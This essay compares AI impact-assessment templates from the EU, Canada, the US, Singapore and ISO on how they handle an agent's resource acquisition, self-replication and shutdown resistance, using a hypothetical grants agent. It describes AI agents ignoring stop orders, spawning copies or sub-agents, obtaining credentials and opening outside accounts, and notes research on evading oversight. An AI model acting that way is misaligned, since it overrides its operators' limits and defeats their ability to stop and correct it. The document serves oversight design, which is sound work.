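The provider has a regulator, unlike an organisation using NIST's framework. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

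Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told the outlet he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a large fine. It is too early to know whether he is right, or whether the AI Office will look closely at loss of control.

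Side by side, the two instruments come out like this:

| Hazard | Article 27 (deployers) | Code of Practice (model providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Absent | Indirect, and fairly strong: power-seeking, access to tools and computing power |
| Self-replication | Absent | Explicit |
| Self-proliferation through sub-agents | Absent | Indirect: collusion and interaction with other AI systems |
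| Shutdown resistance | Indirect, and weak: description of human oversight | Explicit |
| Effect of the answer | The deployer notifies an authority | The provider must mitigate an unacceptable risk or hold the model back |

One could defend this division because model providers have the weights, testing staff and computing power, and one good evaluation can serve thousands of deployers. Few benefits offices could test for self-replication. But the division works only if the findings reach the people who connect the model to real accounts, and if somebody examines the hazards those connections create.

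### What the provider must pass on

Under Article 53, a provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies and public bodies that build the model into an AI system, to help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is for, the acceptable uses, how it interacts with outside software, and the technical means of integrating it. The list doesn't include test results on loss of control.

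A department could argue that a model's known tendency to delay halting is a limitation that the provider must disclose. That seems a sensible reading, but the provider might reply that it has supplied everything on the list. The fuller report under the Code goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and that summary may not mention how the model behaves when someone halts it mid-queue.

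The right to documentation also belongs to organisations that build systems, and a mere deployer doesn't have it. What the department receives depends a lot on how it got its agent:

- **It builds the grants agent on a commercial model.** The department is then a provider of an AI system as well as its deployer, and can demand the model documentation.
- **It buys a finished grants agent.** The documentation goes to the vendor. Since the agent probably isn't high-risk, the Act doesn't oblige the vendor to supply the detailed instructions for use that come with high-risk systems.
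- **It builds the hardship agent on a commercial model.** The department is the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, it and the model supplier must agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access it needs to comply.

The third arrangement is best for the department, which could insist that the agreement include results of tests on stop orders. It also brings the most work, because the department takes on the provider's duties on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

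Article 25 also covers cases where somebody turns an existing system into a high-risk one. It now requires the original provider to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and to give access for testing. This would help a department that bought an agent to handle business grants and then used it for hardship payments. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of sale may be enough.

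The complaint procedures are divided in the same way. An organisation that builds on a model can complain to the Commission if the model provider withholds information, as Help Net Security explains. The general complaints tool, open to everyone else, does not cover model providers' duties. A department that bought a finished agent would therefore have to persuade its vendor to complain.

### Who assesses the assembled agent

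Some hazards appear only once a model has tools and money. A model provider can't know that a particular department gave its agent a credential with administrator rights, or that the cloud account restarts stopped jobs automatically. The Code requires signatories to test models with tools like those they expect customers to use. These tests should reveal a model that tends to ignore commands to stop during ordinary office work, but they won't reveal the cloud account's restart setting.

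Lawyers disagree about whether the Act deals with this adequately. Nannini and colleagues think it does in principle. The Act doesn't mention agents because legislators chose to regulate AI systems whatever their design, and an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of a system. The Act therefore divides responsibility for an agent built on another company's model. The model's provider is responsible for the model, while the system's provider and deployer are responsible for what surrounds it.

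Osmond and Jego argue that this separation "collapses" in practice. A deployer who adds software that lets an open model act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database, has fundamentally changed what the model can do, and they find no clear rule for who is liable. They also object that the Act relies on a system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, when nobody can foresee the individual steps an agent will take.

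Nannini and colleagues have the better of the first point. The Act's roles aren't fixed to particular organisations, and a deployer that assembles an agent can simply become its provider as well. On foreseeability, Osmond and Jego go further than they need to. Elsewhere in the same article they write that the instructions and tools an agent receives strictly limit its purpose. If so, a department can foresee a good deal by looking at the tools, even if it can't predict any single step. (The instructions are a weaker limit, as the copying experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 showed.)

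The two papers agree more on what to examine. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look at permissions, isolation and the software around the model. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects, which is close to Singapore's method. They also want limits on an agent's privileges enforced outside the model, and warn that training could teach an agent to evade oversight. In their view, a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

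They admit that providers have had little official help. By early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the Act's help desk called its thinking on the subject "only preliminary". Technical standards should eventually fill in the details, and the draft standard on risk management takes a system's autonomy into account. But another group, the Future Society, concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

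The grants agent probably isn't high-risk, so better standards for high-risk systems would still not cover it. An Article 27 assessment would consider harm to applicants, but the department probably doesn't have to complete one. The provider of the agent's model must consider self-replication and loss of control in general, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check what this agent could do with its budget. Privacy and cyber-security laws may still apply, and they could lead someone to examine the credentials.

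Supervision is divided too. The AI Office oversees models, along with systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. National authorities oversee most other systems and the departments that use them. If the grants agent kept working after a halt, the cause might be the model, the department's instructions or the cloud account, and no single authority would be responsible for all three. If the model company also provided the agent, a national authority could ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office would have up to four months to say whether it intended to act.

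## What the instruments have in common and why most say little about these hazards

In the EU, model providers that sign the Code of Practice must examine self-replication and loss of control, while deployers assess harm to people's rights. The other instruments divide the work in a similar way, though less neatly:

| Instrument | Legal force | Who uses it | Resource acquisition | Self-replication | Shutdown resistance |
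|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Binding on federal departments | Deployer | Indirect, weak | Absent | Absent |
| Canada's guide on agentic AI | Advice | Deployer | Indirect, fairly strong | Absent | Indirect, fairly strong |
| NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | Voluntary | Developer or deployer | Indirect, weak | Absent | Indirect |
| Berkeley profile for agents | Voluntary | Developer or deployer | Explicit, within self-proliferation | Explicit | Explicit |
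| Singapore's IMDA guide | Voluntary | Deployer | Indirect, fairly strong | Absent | Indirect |
| Singapore's ARC framework | Voluntary | Developer or deployer | Explicit for access and spending | Absent | Indirect, weak |
| EU Article 27 assessment | Law, from December 2027 | Certain deployers | Absent | Absent | Indirect, weak |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to meet legal duties | Model provider | Indirect, fairly strong | Explicit | Explicit |

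The instruments differ most clearly on self-replication. The Berkeley profile and the EU Code name it, while the other six contain nothing likely to reveal it. The instruments are better at revealing resource acquisition because limits on spending and permissions are ordinary good practice, so an assessor can come across the hazard without having heard of it. But few offices outside computer security routinely check whether a program could copy itself.

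Only two of the eight instruments, Canada's questionnaire and the Article 27 assessment, are compulsory for a deployer. They have the weakest coverage, and neither names any of the three hazards. A department that did only what these rules require could deploy an agent without considering any of them.

Voluntary documents can gain legal weight. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Colorado's original AI Act recognised NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A deployer therefore can't assume that a voluntary framework will stay optional, or that following it will continue to provide a legal defence.

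### Two more templates

These eight instruments are not a random sample, so it is worth checking the pattern against two more templates.

US federal agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, set this rule in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The definition covers an "entity's" access to critical government resources, so it can protect a company applying for a grant, which the EU's list probably doesn't.

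OMB says a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. It presumes a use is high-impact when AI is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal benefits, including loans. If the grants department were a US agency, it could argue that its agent only sorts files and that officers make the awards. But to claim that a presumption doesn't fit, an official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

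The assessment itself has seven parts:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the model's capability
- potential impacts on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and savings
- an independent review from within the agency
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The agency would probably list the agent's budget under costs, as money it expects to spend, and would not have to state what stops the agent from spending more. The independent reviewer must identify "any potential concerns or gaps", which could include sub-agents if the reviewer thought of them. Nothing else in the list would lead anyone to consider the three hazards, so the list covers none of them.

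OMB comes closer to addressing shutdown resistance in the practices that accompany the assessment. Agencies must make sure the AI has a suitable fail-safe, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". They must also monitor for unforeseen circumstances and safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply with the required practices. These requirements are stronger than anything in Article 27. But an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots certified by that officer are exempt, although agencies should still apply the practices where practicable.

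The other template is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It is the final draft, dated January 2025, of ISO/IEC 42005, and the first edition followed that May. It offers guidance to organisations that develop, provide or use AI on assessing how a system affects individuals, groups and societies.

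The draft's definitions and its clauses on setting up an assessment do not mention any of the three hazards. In the draft, misuse results from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The sample template has one heading for this misuse and another for system failure. An agent that rents an extra machine to meet a deadline does not fit well under either, because it is carrying out its task and no user has misused it.

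ISO/IEC also advises organisations to reassess a system before they make a significant change to it or its surroundings. Like the similar advice in Canada's guide, this can't trigger a reassessment when the agent obtains a credential by itself. ISO/IEC's advice to consider assessing connected systems together is more useful, because it would at least put the sub-agents on the same form as the agent that starts them.

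Both templates fit the pattern. M-25-21 has more force than the voluntary standard because it is compulsory, but it wouldn't lead an assessor to ask whether an agent stops when told to.

### What 684 federal documents mention

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (September 2026) gives a wider view of how often policymakers raise these subjects. It covers 684 US federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Each document received a score for each of 24 risks: 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly with no specific measures, and 3 if it clearly described measures, typically in at least a paragraph.

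| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
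| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

The categories don't match the three hazards exactly. "AI pursuing its own goals" includes systems that seek power or self-proliferate. Self-proliferation also appears under "dangerous capabilities", alongside others such as weapons development and persuasion, so the 38 documents in the first category are not a full count of those that cover it. A document about AI and biological weapons would be among the 123 in the second category even if it never mentioned self-replication. Neither category's description mentions shutdown.

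Of the documents that mention AI pursuing its own goals, 26% cover it in detail, compared with 22% for security vulnerabilities. The difference means little with only 38 documents, but the similar rates suggest that coverage is scarce mainly because few documents mention the subject at all.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the scoring. A pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test for a job of this size, and Hung and colleagues recommend more extensive validation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents results from the same project, warns that the model sometimes finds coverage that isn't there, particularly in documents full of governance language. If so, the true counts are probably lower. Scattered errors can't explain the gap between 332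 and 38, but they could easily explain a difference of a few documents.

The study is only indirect evidence about assessment templates. Its documents include bills that may never become law, and it counts a narrow provision as much as a major executive order. One document, for example, concerns a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and would not be expected to discuss self-replication. The collection also leaves out general laws on spending or computer security that could restrain an AI agent without mentioning AI. Still, the counts show that someone drafting a federal template would rarely have found these hazards discussed in the surrounding policy documents.

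### Why the coverage is thin

Many of these instruments begin with a decision about a person. Canada's Directive applies only to administrative decisions, Article 27 concerns people's fundamental rights, and OMB asks whether AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. In such assessments, an agent's credentials are background detail. As expected, the documents written specifically about agents cover resource acquisition better, and mostly cover stopping better too. However, Canada's guide and both Singapore frameworks are among these documents, and they omit self-replication. NIST's framework, which isn't tied to decisions about people, also omits it. The focus on decisions therefore better explains why instruments omit budgets and stop buttons than why they omit self-replication.

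NIST cited a lack of evidence to explain why its Generative AI Profile says little about these hazards, and the dates partly support that explanation. Canada's questionnaire dates from 2019, when departments had no agents to ask about. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring method for organisations that build their own agents, also suggests that general frameworks may miss agents because of when they were published. Revision is also slow. Hung and colleagues found that several federal measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. A measure that takes that long could miss most of the published experiments on shutdown.

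Thin evidence gave authors a respectable reason to omit these hazards, particularly self-replication, but others had the same evidence and chose to include them. EU legislators put self-replication into recital 110 in 2024, the year NIST left it out, and the Berkeley team had published an example of it by January 2025. When Canada published its guide on agents in May 2026, researchers had already measured resistance to shutdown.

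Research on impact assessment suggests another reason. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2021 that institutions construct "impacts" as stand-ins for harms, in forms they can measure and hold somebody accountable for. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst argued the same year that organisations would carry out these assessments according to their own habits and incentives, including the wish to avoid liability. The harm to a wrongly refused applicant fits such a system well, because she can complain, a lawyer can identify the law that protects her, and a statistician can compare refusal rates. But when an agent leaves an account open with an outside company, there may be nobody to complain.

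Hung and colleagues similarly suggest that in federal policy, risks that match an established category, such as privacy or security, receive more attention, and gaps tend to appear where harm is indirect or responsibility is unclear. Resource acquisition only partly fits this account. Governments have long audited unauthorised spending by their own staff, and a broken spending limit is much easier to measure than unfairness, so the gap must come from unclear responsibility. Staff who assess impacts on the public probably regard spending and access as somebody else's job.

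Several instruments formally leave these hazards to other specialists, which probably helps explain why they say little about them. OMB keeps the review of an AI use separate from the security authorisation of the computer system it runs on. Canada's Directive has a separate security risk assessment. The EU makes model providers responsible for addressing the risk of loss of control. Each arrangement is sensible. Security staff, for example, know more about credentials than a benefits office does.

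When hazards are left to security reviews, the reviews can end up addressing a different problem. In the study of federal documents, the security category covers weaknesses that somebody could exploit, and security reviews generally look for intruders, not for misuse by the agent itself. The six cyber-security agencies did consider such misuse in their 2026 advice, so security professionals can address it, but the impact assessments include no check on whether they have.

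Koch and Wellbrock (2026) describe a related gap in *Beyond Task Success*, a review of 24 hand-picked sources. They found that the NIST and ISO documents set out obligations without specifying where, in a running system, someone should check or block an action. An assessor can therefore record that purchases need approval, and an engineer can build the agent, without either deciding which software will hold a purchase until it is approved. Koch and Wellbrock are independent researchers working from a small sample, but their description matches the instruments in the table quite well.

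The main reason seems to be that these hazards are left to other specialists. This explains the missing questions about spending and stopping, and the EU's decision to assign self-replication to model providers. Limited evidence is a more important reason for self-replication than for the other two hazards. Ten instruments are too few to separate these causes properly, and questions could also be missing simply because a committee had never heard of an agent ignoring a stop order.

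### Can a grants office assess self-replication?

The main objection to adding such questions is that the people filling in the form can't answer them. Testers need a secure environment, specialised tasks and, for a full copy, the model's weights to find out whether a model can copy itself. They also need scenarios that the model won't recognise as tests to find out whether it does so unprompted. A grants office has none of these, so its staff would guess or repeat the supplier's marketing claims, and the completed form would give senior officials false assurance that somebody had investigated.

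Having each deployer run its own evaluation would also be wasteful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A few thorough evaluations could therefore serve most deployers.

Many experts would sympathise with the objection. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable.

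They also rated "dangerous capabilities", the category that includes self-proliferation, among the most severe risks, with an average estimated chance of 21.5% for a catastrophe within five years if organisations continued their existing practices. The category also includes weapons design and cyber-offence, so the figure is very weak evidence about agents copying themselves. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.

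The objection is right that no deployer should have to estimate the probability that a commercial model will copy itself. But deployers still have something to assess, because whether an agent can spread or overspend also depends on what they have connected to it.

Saeri and colleagues define responsibility in three parts: who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would allow the harm to happen. The provider is clearly the one who can address the model's tendencies, and the department can do little about them. But the department is better placed to address risks in the agent's surroundings. For example, an administrator there can check whether the agent's account is allowed to start new machines, which the model provider can't do. If the department leaves a powerful credential active after the grant round and the agent uses it to open outside accounts, the department's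 inaction is part of the cause.

Organisations already manage people this way. A manager who can't tell whether a new clerk is honest can still set a spending limit, require a second signature for large payments and collect the keys when the clerk leaves.

The grants officer often doesn't control these things either, since the cloud account belongs to the technology branch and the credentials to security. The deploying organisation can still answer the questions, but one person shouldn't be given the whole form. ISO/IEC recommends involving security and operations staff in an assessment and assigning responsibilities according to competence and access to information. Under OMB's separate processes, by contrast, the official who accepts the risk of an AI use might sign without having seen what the security reviewers found.

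A department could impose controls instead of asking about these hazards. For overspending, this is largely enough, because a spending cap can work whatever the agent's reasons. A department with a firm cap and no questionnaire would be safer than one with a thoughtful answer and no cap. The case for skipping the question is weaker when it comes to stopping an agent, because a team that hasn't considered resistance may install a stop button that the agent can disable.

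### Which limits a deployer can enforce

Koch and Wellbrock propose a test that helps to identify which rules an organisation can enforce while an agent is running. It consists of four yes-or-no questions:

- **Observability (O):** can anyone see the event before or as it happens?
- **Decidability (D):** is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- **Timeliness (T):** can somebody intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
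- **Attestability (A):** if enforcement is imperfect, will records show afterwards what happened?

If O, D and T are all true, software can probably enforce the rule as the agent works. If at least one of them is false but A is true, the organisation has to rely mainly on checking afterwards. If nobody can observe the event or reconstruct it later, the organisation has to rely on the system's design for protection.

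A limit on the grants agent's spending passes easily if all its payments go through one account, because the payment service can check each request against a number and block any payment over the limit before money leaves. A ban on working after a stop order should also pass if something outside the agent monitors its processes and can end them.

A rule against installing a copy on an outside server is different because the department can't see into that server. Once the copy is running there, the department's own logs may show only an unexplained connection. The practical protection is to block such connections in advance, a design decision the department can make without knowing how likely the model is to copy itself.

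Koch and Wellbrock built the test from existing literature and ran no new experiments, so it is best treated as a sorting aid. Its results also depend on how the department has set up its systems. For example, if the agent could pay through a second account that finance doesn't monitor, the spending limit would fail the test on observability.

Insurers have reached a similar division of labour. Trout and colleagues advise them to find out about a customer's AI literacy, governance and safeguards around its agents, and to run or require tests. For loss of control on a scale that threatens society, they propose measures beyond the individual customer, such as a mutual insurance fund for model developers and government backstops. Many of the contributors work for insurers or brokers that could profit from this market. But an insurer that asks a deployer useless questions will set the wrong price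 and lose money, a pressure that most people who write government forms don't face.

They also report two surveys that are a little worrying when read together. Nearly half of the underwriters questioned at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and used different wording, so the size of the gap is imprecise, but it gives insurers a reason to ask customers how they manage AI risk.

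### Whether the questions would crowd out present harms

Another objection is that the new questions could draw attention and expert reviewers away from the subjects the forms already cover. Assessors have limited time, and a question about self-replicating software is more exciting than one about whether the training data represent rural businesses. Biased or unexplained refusals can harm applicants now, and these harms could be missed while assessors guard against something that may never happen in a grants office.

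There is no sign in the federal documents that this has happened so far. More than twice as many mention unfair discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals, and nearly four times as many treat it in detail. These counts don't show what would happen to a particular form if someone added questions to it. Discrimination also appears in only about an eighth of the documents, so people who want it assessed have some reason to protect the coverage it gets.

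Much of the conflict disappears if only some systems trigger the questions. Assessors could skip them for software that scores applications and has no budget, credentials or power to start other programs, and spend all their time on fairness. For the grants agent, the two kinds of harm also overlap. A sub-agent that keeps sorting files after an officer has tried to halt it for bias is still harming applicants, and an account opened without permission may contain their records.

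The worry is strongest for scoring. Canada's questionnaire pools its mitigation points, so if the Treasury Board Secretariat added points for a tested stop button, a department could use them to make up for weak work on bias. Answers to the new questions would need consequences separate from those for discrimination and privacy.

### What each side leaves with the deployer

Even someone who accepts the main objection in full has to leave the deployer with something to do. If specialists assess the model, the deployer must obtain their findings and check whether they apply to the way it will use the agent. The opposing argument adds questions about the department's own arrangements:

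| Hazard | Left with the deployer if specialists assess the model | Added if the deployer also assesses the assembled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Whether the supplier tested for unauthorised purchases or access, with tools like the department's | What the agent can spend, open or reach, and who can withdraw each permission |
| Self-replication | Whether anyone has tested the model for copying, both on instruction and unprompted | Whether the agent can install software or start machines, and how staff would notice a second copy |
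| Shutdown resistance | Whether the model stops in the middle of a task, and under what instructions the supplier tested this | Who can stop the agent, whether it could interfere, and whether the stop reaches every sub-agent |

Answers in the middle column depend on the supplier's cooperation, and a department that bought a finished product may have no right to the test results. In that case, "The supplier would not tell us" is an accurate answer, and officials should see it before they approve the agent. Answers in the right-hand column depend mainly on the department's own staff and records. If the department can't establish what the agent can spend or who can stop it, it has found a problem it can fix before launch.

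## How a template could ask about these hazards without becoming a checkbox exercise

The department's staff can find out what the grants agent can spend and who can stop it, but putting these questions on a form doesn't guarantee that they will. They may copy a sentence from a policy document, or tick yes because a procedure exists somewhere. How people complete existing assessments is the best guide to how they would treat new questions, though few researchers have measured this.

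### How people complete assessments now

The Government of Canada's published assessment of its Employment Insurance model repeats the same paragraph in answer to six questions. The paragraph is about cutting a backlog so that officers can concentrate on important cases. This is a fair answer to the question about public benefits, but the team also gave it as the reason the model would have little effect on people's rights and freedoms, which the paragraph doesn't mention.

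Elsewhere, the team said the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four points to the risk score. It also said the system used information in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned one mitigation point. These answers seem to conflict, though the team may have taken "closed" to mean closed to the public. The form accepted both, and because the project came out at Level I, no outside expert had to read them. The team also said it had no process to grant, monitor and revoke access to the system. The only consequence the form imposed was that the team earned no points for that question.

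That is a single document, and the model it describes is fairly harmless. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises another Canadian assessment, of a tool that reads employee reviews, for containing little about why the tool might produce undesirable effects. It also describes a Chinese filing scheme in which companies write short answers about their algorithms. Two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment examined part of the filing for a "hot search" feature on Weibo, a social media site, and concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents. Free-text boxes can still produce empty answers, but a reviewer could turn the scholars' complaint into a test by asking whether a stranger to the project could have written the answer.

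Older kinds of assessment have been studied in larger numbers. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on how several countries assess the effects of proposed policies. In one study of 31 regulatory assessments from the EU and UK, 16 showed signs of perfunctory use and 13 helped officials understand the issue, though an assessment could fall into more than one category. In another study, only half of 54 health impact assessments reached decision-makers. Sweden produced almost 10,000 regulatory assessments over five years in the mid-2000s, and the great majority were a few sentences long.

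These figures concern policies, not software, and many are old. The review also warns that academics find it easier to criticise assessments than to praise them. But it also reports that many of 47 health assessments in Australia and New Zealand led to real changes, and that more sectors in Ireland took part in environmental assessment after legal challenges to poor assessments and pressure from an active environmental agency. The Irish case suggests that the consequences of a poor assessment matter at least as much as the wording of the questions.

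For AI, the closest thing to an experiment is a classroom exercise by Johnson and Heidari, reported in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). They randomly divided 38 university students into teams of three or four. Each team had part of an 80-minute class to complete a template for an imagined video-chat product, using one from Canada's Treasury Board, the US Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. The students answered the same questions about the product's risks before and after completing the template.

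Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and their new concerns tended to match the questions in the template they had used. The five who listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards had all used Microsoft's template, which prompts for it. Several who had used the US template worried about children, and only that template contained a question about under-18s. The sample was small and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, but an hour's general discussion would not easily explain these results. The pattern suggests that a question about stopping an agent would get more assessors to think about stopping it.

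Getting people to think about a hazard does not necessarily lead them to find a fault. One student complained that Canada's mitigation questions covered whether a procedure existed but not what it should contain. Another wanted to go back through a finished draft to see which other choices would have lowered the score. That student may only have wanted to understand the scoring, but a team trying to game it would do the same thing.

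The remaining evidence is mostly opinion, and none of it establishes that a form led anyone to catch a problem. In Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, two officials who run Canada's scheme said that assessments get better when lawyers and subject specialists work on them alongside technical staff. One of them also thought that quality had improved over five years. They have probably read more of these assessments than anyone, but they have an interest in the scheme's success, and Kaye reports no measure of quality for the 22 assessments published by then. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on work with Britain's National Health Service to trial assessments in health care, and argues that they are useful for accountability. Participants in the study *Co-designing an AI Impact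 Assessment Report Template* (2024) said they could imagine using the template for guiding design as well as for compliance.

Kaye describes one suggestive case. William Tao, an immigration lawyer, was surprised to find a supporting analysis published alongside the assessment of a tool that triages work permit applications. The analysis helped him and his colleagues discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted people. They found the analysis more useful than they had come to expect the form to be.

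### What should count as an answer

A template for agents could begin by asking whether the system can spend money, use credentials to change anything, start other software or obtain new access without a person approving each action. If the answer is no, the team skips the rest, as the Employment Insurance team probably could. Some of Johnson and Heidari's students complained about questions that didn't apply to their product, and screening would prevent much of that. But a busy team has a reason to answer no, and a wrong no would remove every later question, so an administrator of the system's accounts should confirm the answer.

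Teams that answer yes would then list what the agent can obtain, spend, create and reach, much as in Singapore's capability method. They should export the permissions from the account settings, because people forget what they have granted. This takes staff time, and the list starts going out of date immediately.

Each important answer should have a test result, a software-enforced limit or a log attached. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 assessments and eight interviews at an audio-streaming platform that already does something similar. The platform's template required teams to state whether they had measured unequal outcomes for creators or listeners. If so, they described the test and its results, and if not, they described which tests were necessary and when they planned to run them, so that somebody could follow up.

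This approach creates more work. Ashar and colleagues found difficulties in choosing methods, dealing with existing infrastructure, and getting time and priority for the work. A grants office told to "attach a test" would have all three, so a central team should supply a standard halt test that an administrator can run. Attachments also create a security risk, because a full list of an agent's credentials would help an attacker. The department could publish a summary and keep the details for reviewers.

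Someone must then be able to act on the answers. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) draw on case studies that include a computer-vision pilot in San José. They think the most important question is how an organisation responds once it has the evidence. The template should name one official who can refuse deployment, and record the decision and the reason. Ideally, this official's targets wouldn't depend on the launch. However, an official who is blamed for any failure may refuse too often, and one without technical support may approve whatever they are sent.

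Independent review is hard to arrange. Andrew Selbst points out in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that an assessment relies on expertise and information that only a project's creators have. A reviewer who sees only the form can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true, so the reviewer of an agent should have access to the running system and repeat at least one test. Few people can do this well, and their time is expensive, so sharing reviews would help. The Government of the Netherlands (2024), reporting on pilots of its own rights assessment, recommends better coordination where municipalities use the same algorithm. If ten departments bought the same agent, one reviewer could examine the product, and local staff could check each department's permissions and accounts.

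When an agent gets a new tool or permission, staff should reassess only the lines of the form it affects and repeat the halt test. If every new credential required a whole new form, staff would save up their changes or describe them as maintenance. An automatic alert from the account system should trigger the reassessment, since it would also catch permissions the agent had obtained for itself inside the department. The alert wouldn't catch an account with an outside company, and somebody would have to deal with some false alarms.

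Finally, "unknown" should count as the riskiest answer, the reverse of the rule in Canada's questionnaire. If admitting ignorance counts against a team as much as reporting a problem, the team may guess that there is no problem. Requiring an attachment for the reassuring answer removes most of the benefit of guessing. The rule would also be harsh on projects at the design stage, when many facts are still unknown, so the template should allow a provisional result then and apply the rule in full before launch.

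The results should stay separate from the scores for fairness and privacy. The simplest way to do this is to block the agent's launch until the named official has accepted each answer or imposed a condition.

### The grants agent, worked through

The questions and answers in this example are illustrations. They aren't part of any established standard, and nobody has tested them on real assessors.

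The grants agent can buy record searches and start sub-agents without approval, so the department answers yes to the screening question. An administrator exports the account settings, and the team fills in the inventory:

| | What the settings allow | What the task needs | Change before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | New access keys for the cloud account | No new keys | Remove the permission |
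| Spend | Up to $2,000 a month on searches; no cap on cloud jobs | Both, within limits | Cap cloud jobs at $500 a month |
| Create | Cloud jobs, new machines and any number of sub-agents | Jobs and up to ten sub-agents | Remove the power to create machines; enforce the cap of ten |
| Reach | Public registers, the grants queue, supplier records, any website | Registers, the queue and the model provider | Remove access to supplier records; block other websites |

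The inventory has already led to changes, though nobody has yet answered a question about a hazard. The next step is to check that the new limits work:

| Hazard | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Resource acquisition | Does the agent have only the access it needs? | What is the limit on each budget and credential, what enforces it, and what happened when someone tried to exceed it? How would staff discover an outside account? |
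| Self-replication and sub-agents | Can the agent copy itself? | Can the agent install software, start machines or start other agents? What stops it at the limit? When did someone last compare the agents running with the approved list, and what did they find? |
| Shutdown resistance | Can a person shut the agent down? | When did someone last stop the agent in the middle of a task, who did it, and how long did it take? Did the test cover every sub-agent and credential? Could the agent block or undo the stop? |

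A poor answer on resource acquisition would be "Yes. The agent's access complies with departmental security policy." Someone who knew nothing about the agent could have written that. The named official should send it back because it contains no limit that anyone could check.

A good answer might read: "The payment service blocks searches once the monthly total reaches $2,000. On 9 September a finance officer used the agent's credentials to attempt a purchase above the limit, and the service refused it. We then tried to read supplier records with the same credentials and succeeded, because an old group permission remained. Security removed it on 11 September, and the second attempt failed. The agent has no departmental email address, which most companies require to confirm a new account, and the network blocks websites outside its list. We would look for outside accounts by checking the blocked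 requests every week." The official could approve this on condition that somebody does the weekly check. Trying to read the supplier records was useful because the team had believed that the permission was gone.

Even an honest team could give an incomplete answer to the weak question about copying. "No, because the supplier hosts the model" is correct about the model's weights, and most reviewers would probably accept it, but it leaves out the software around the model.

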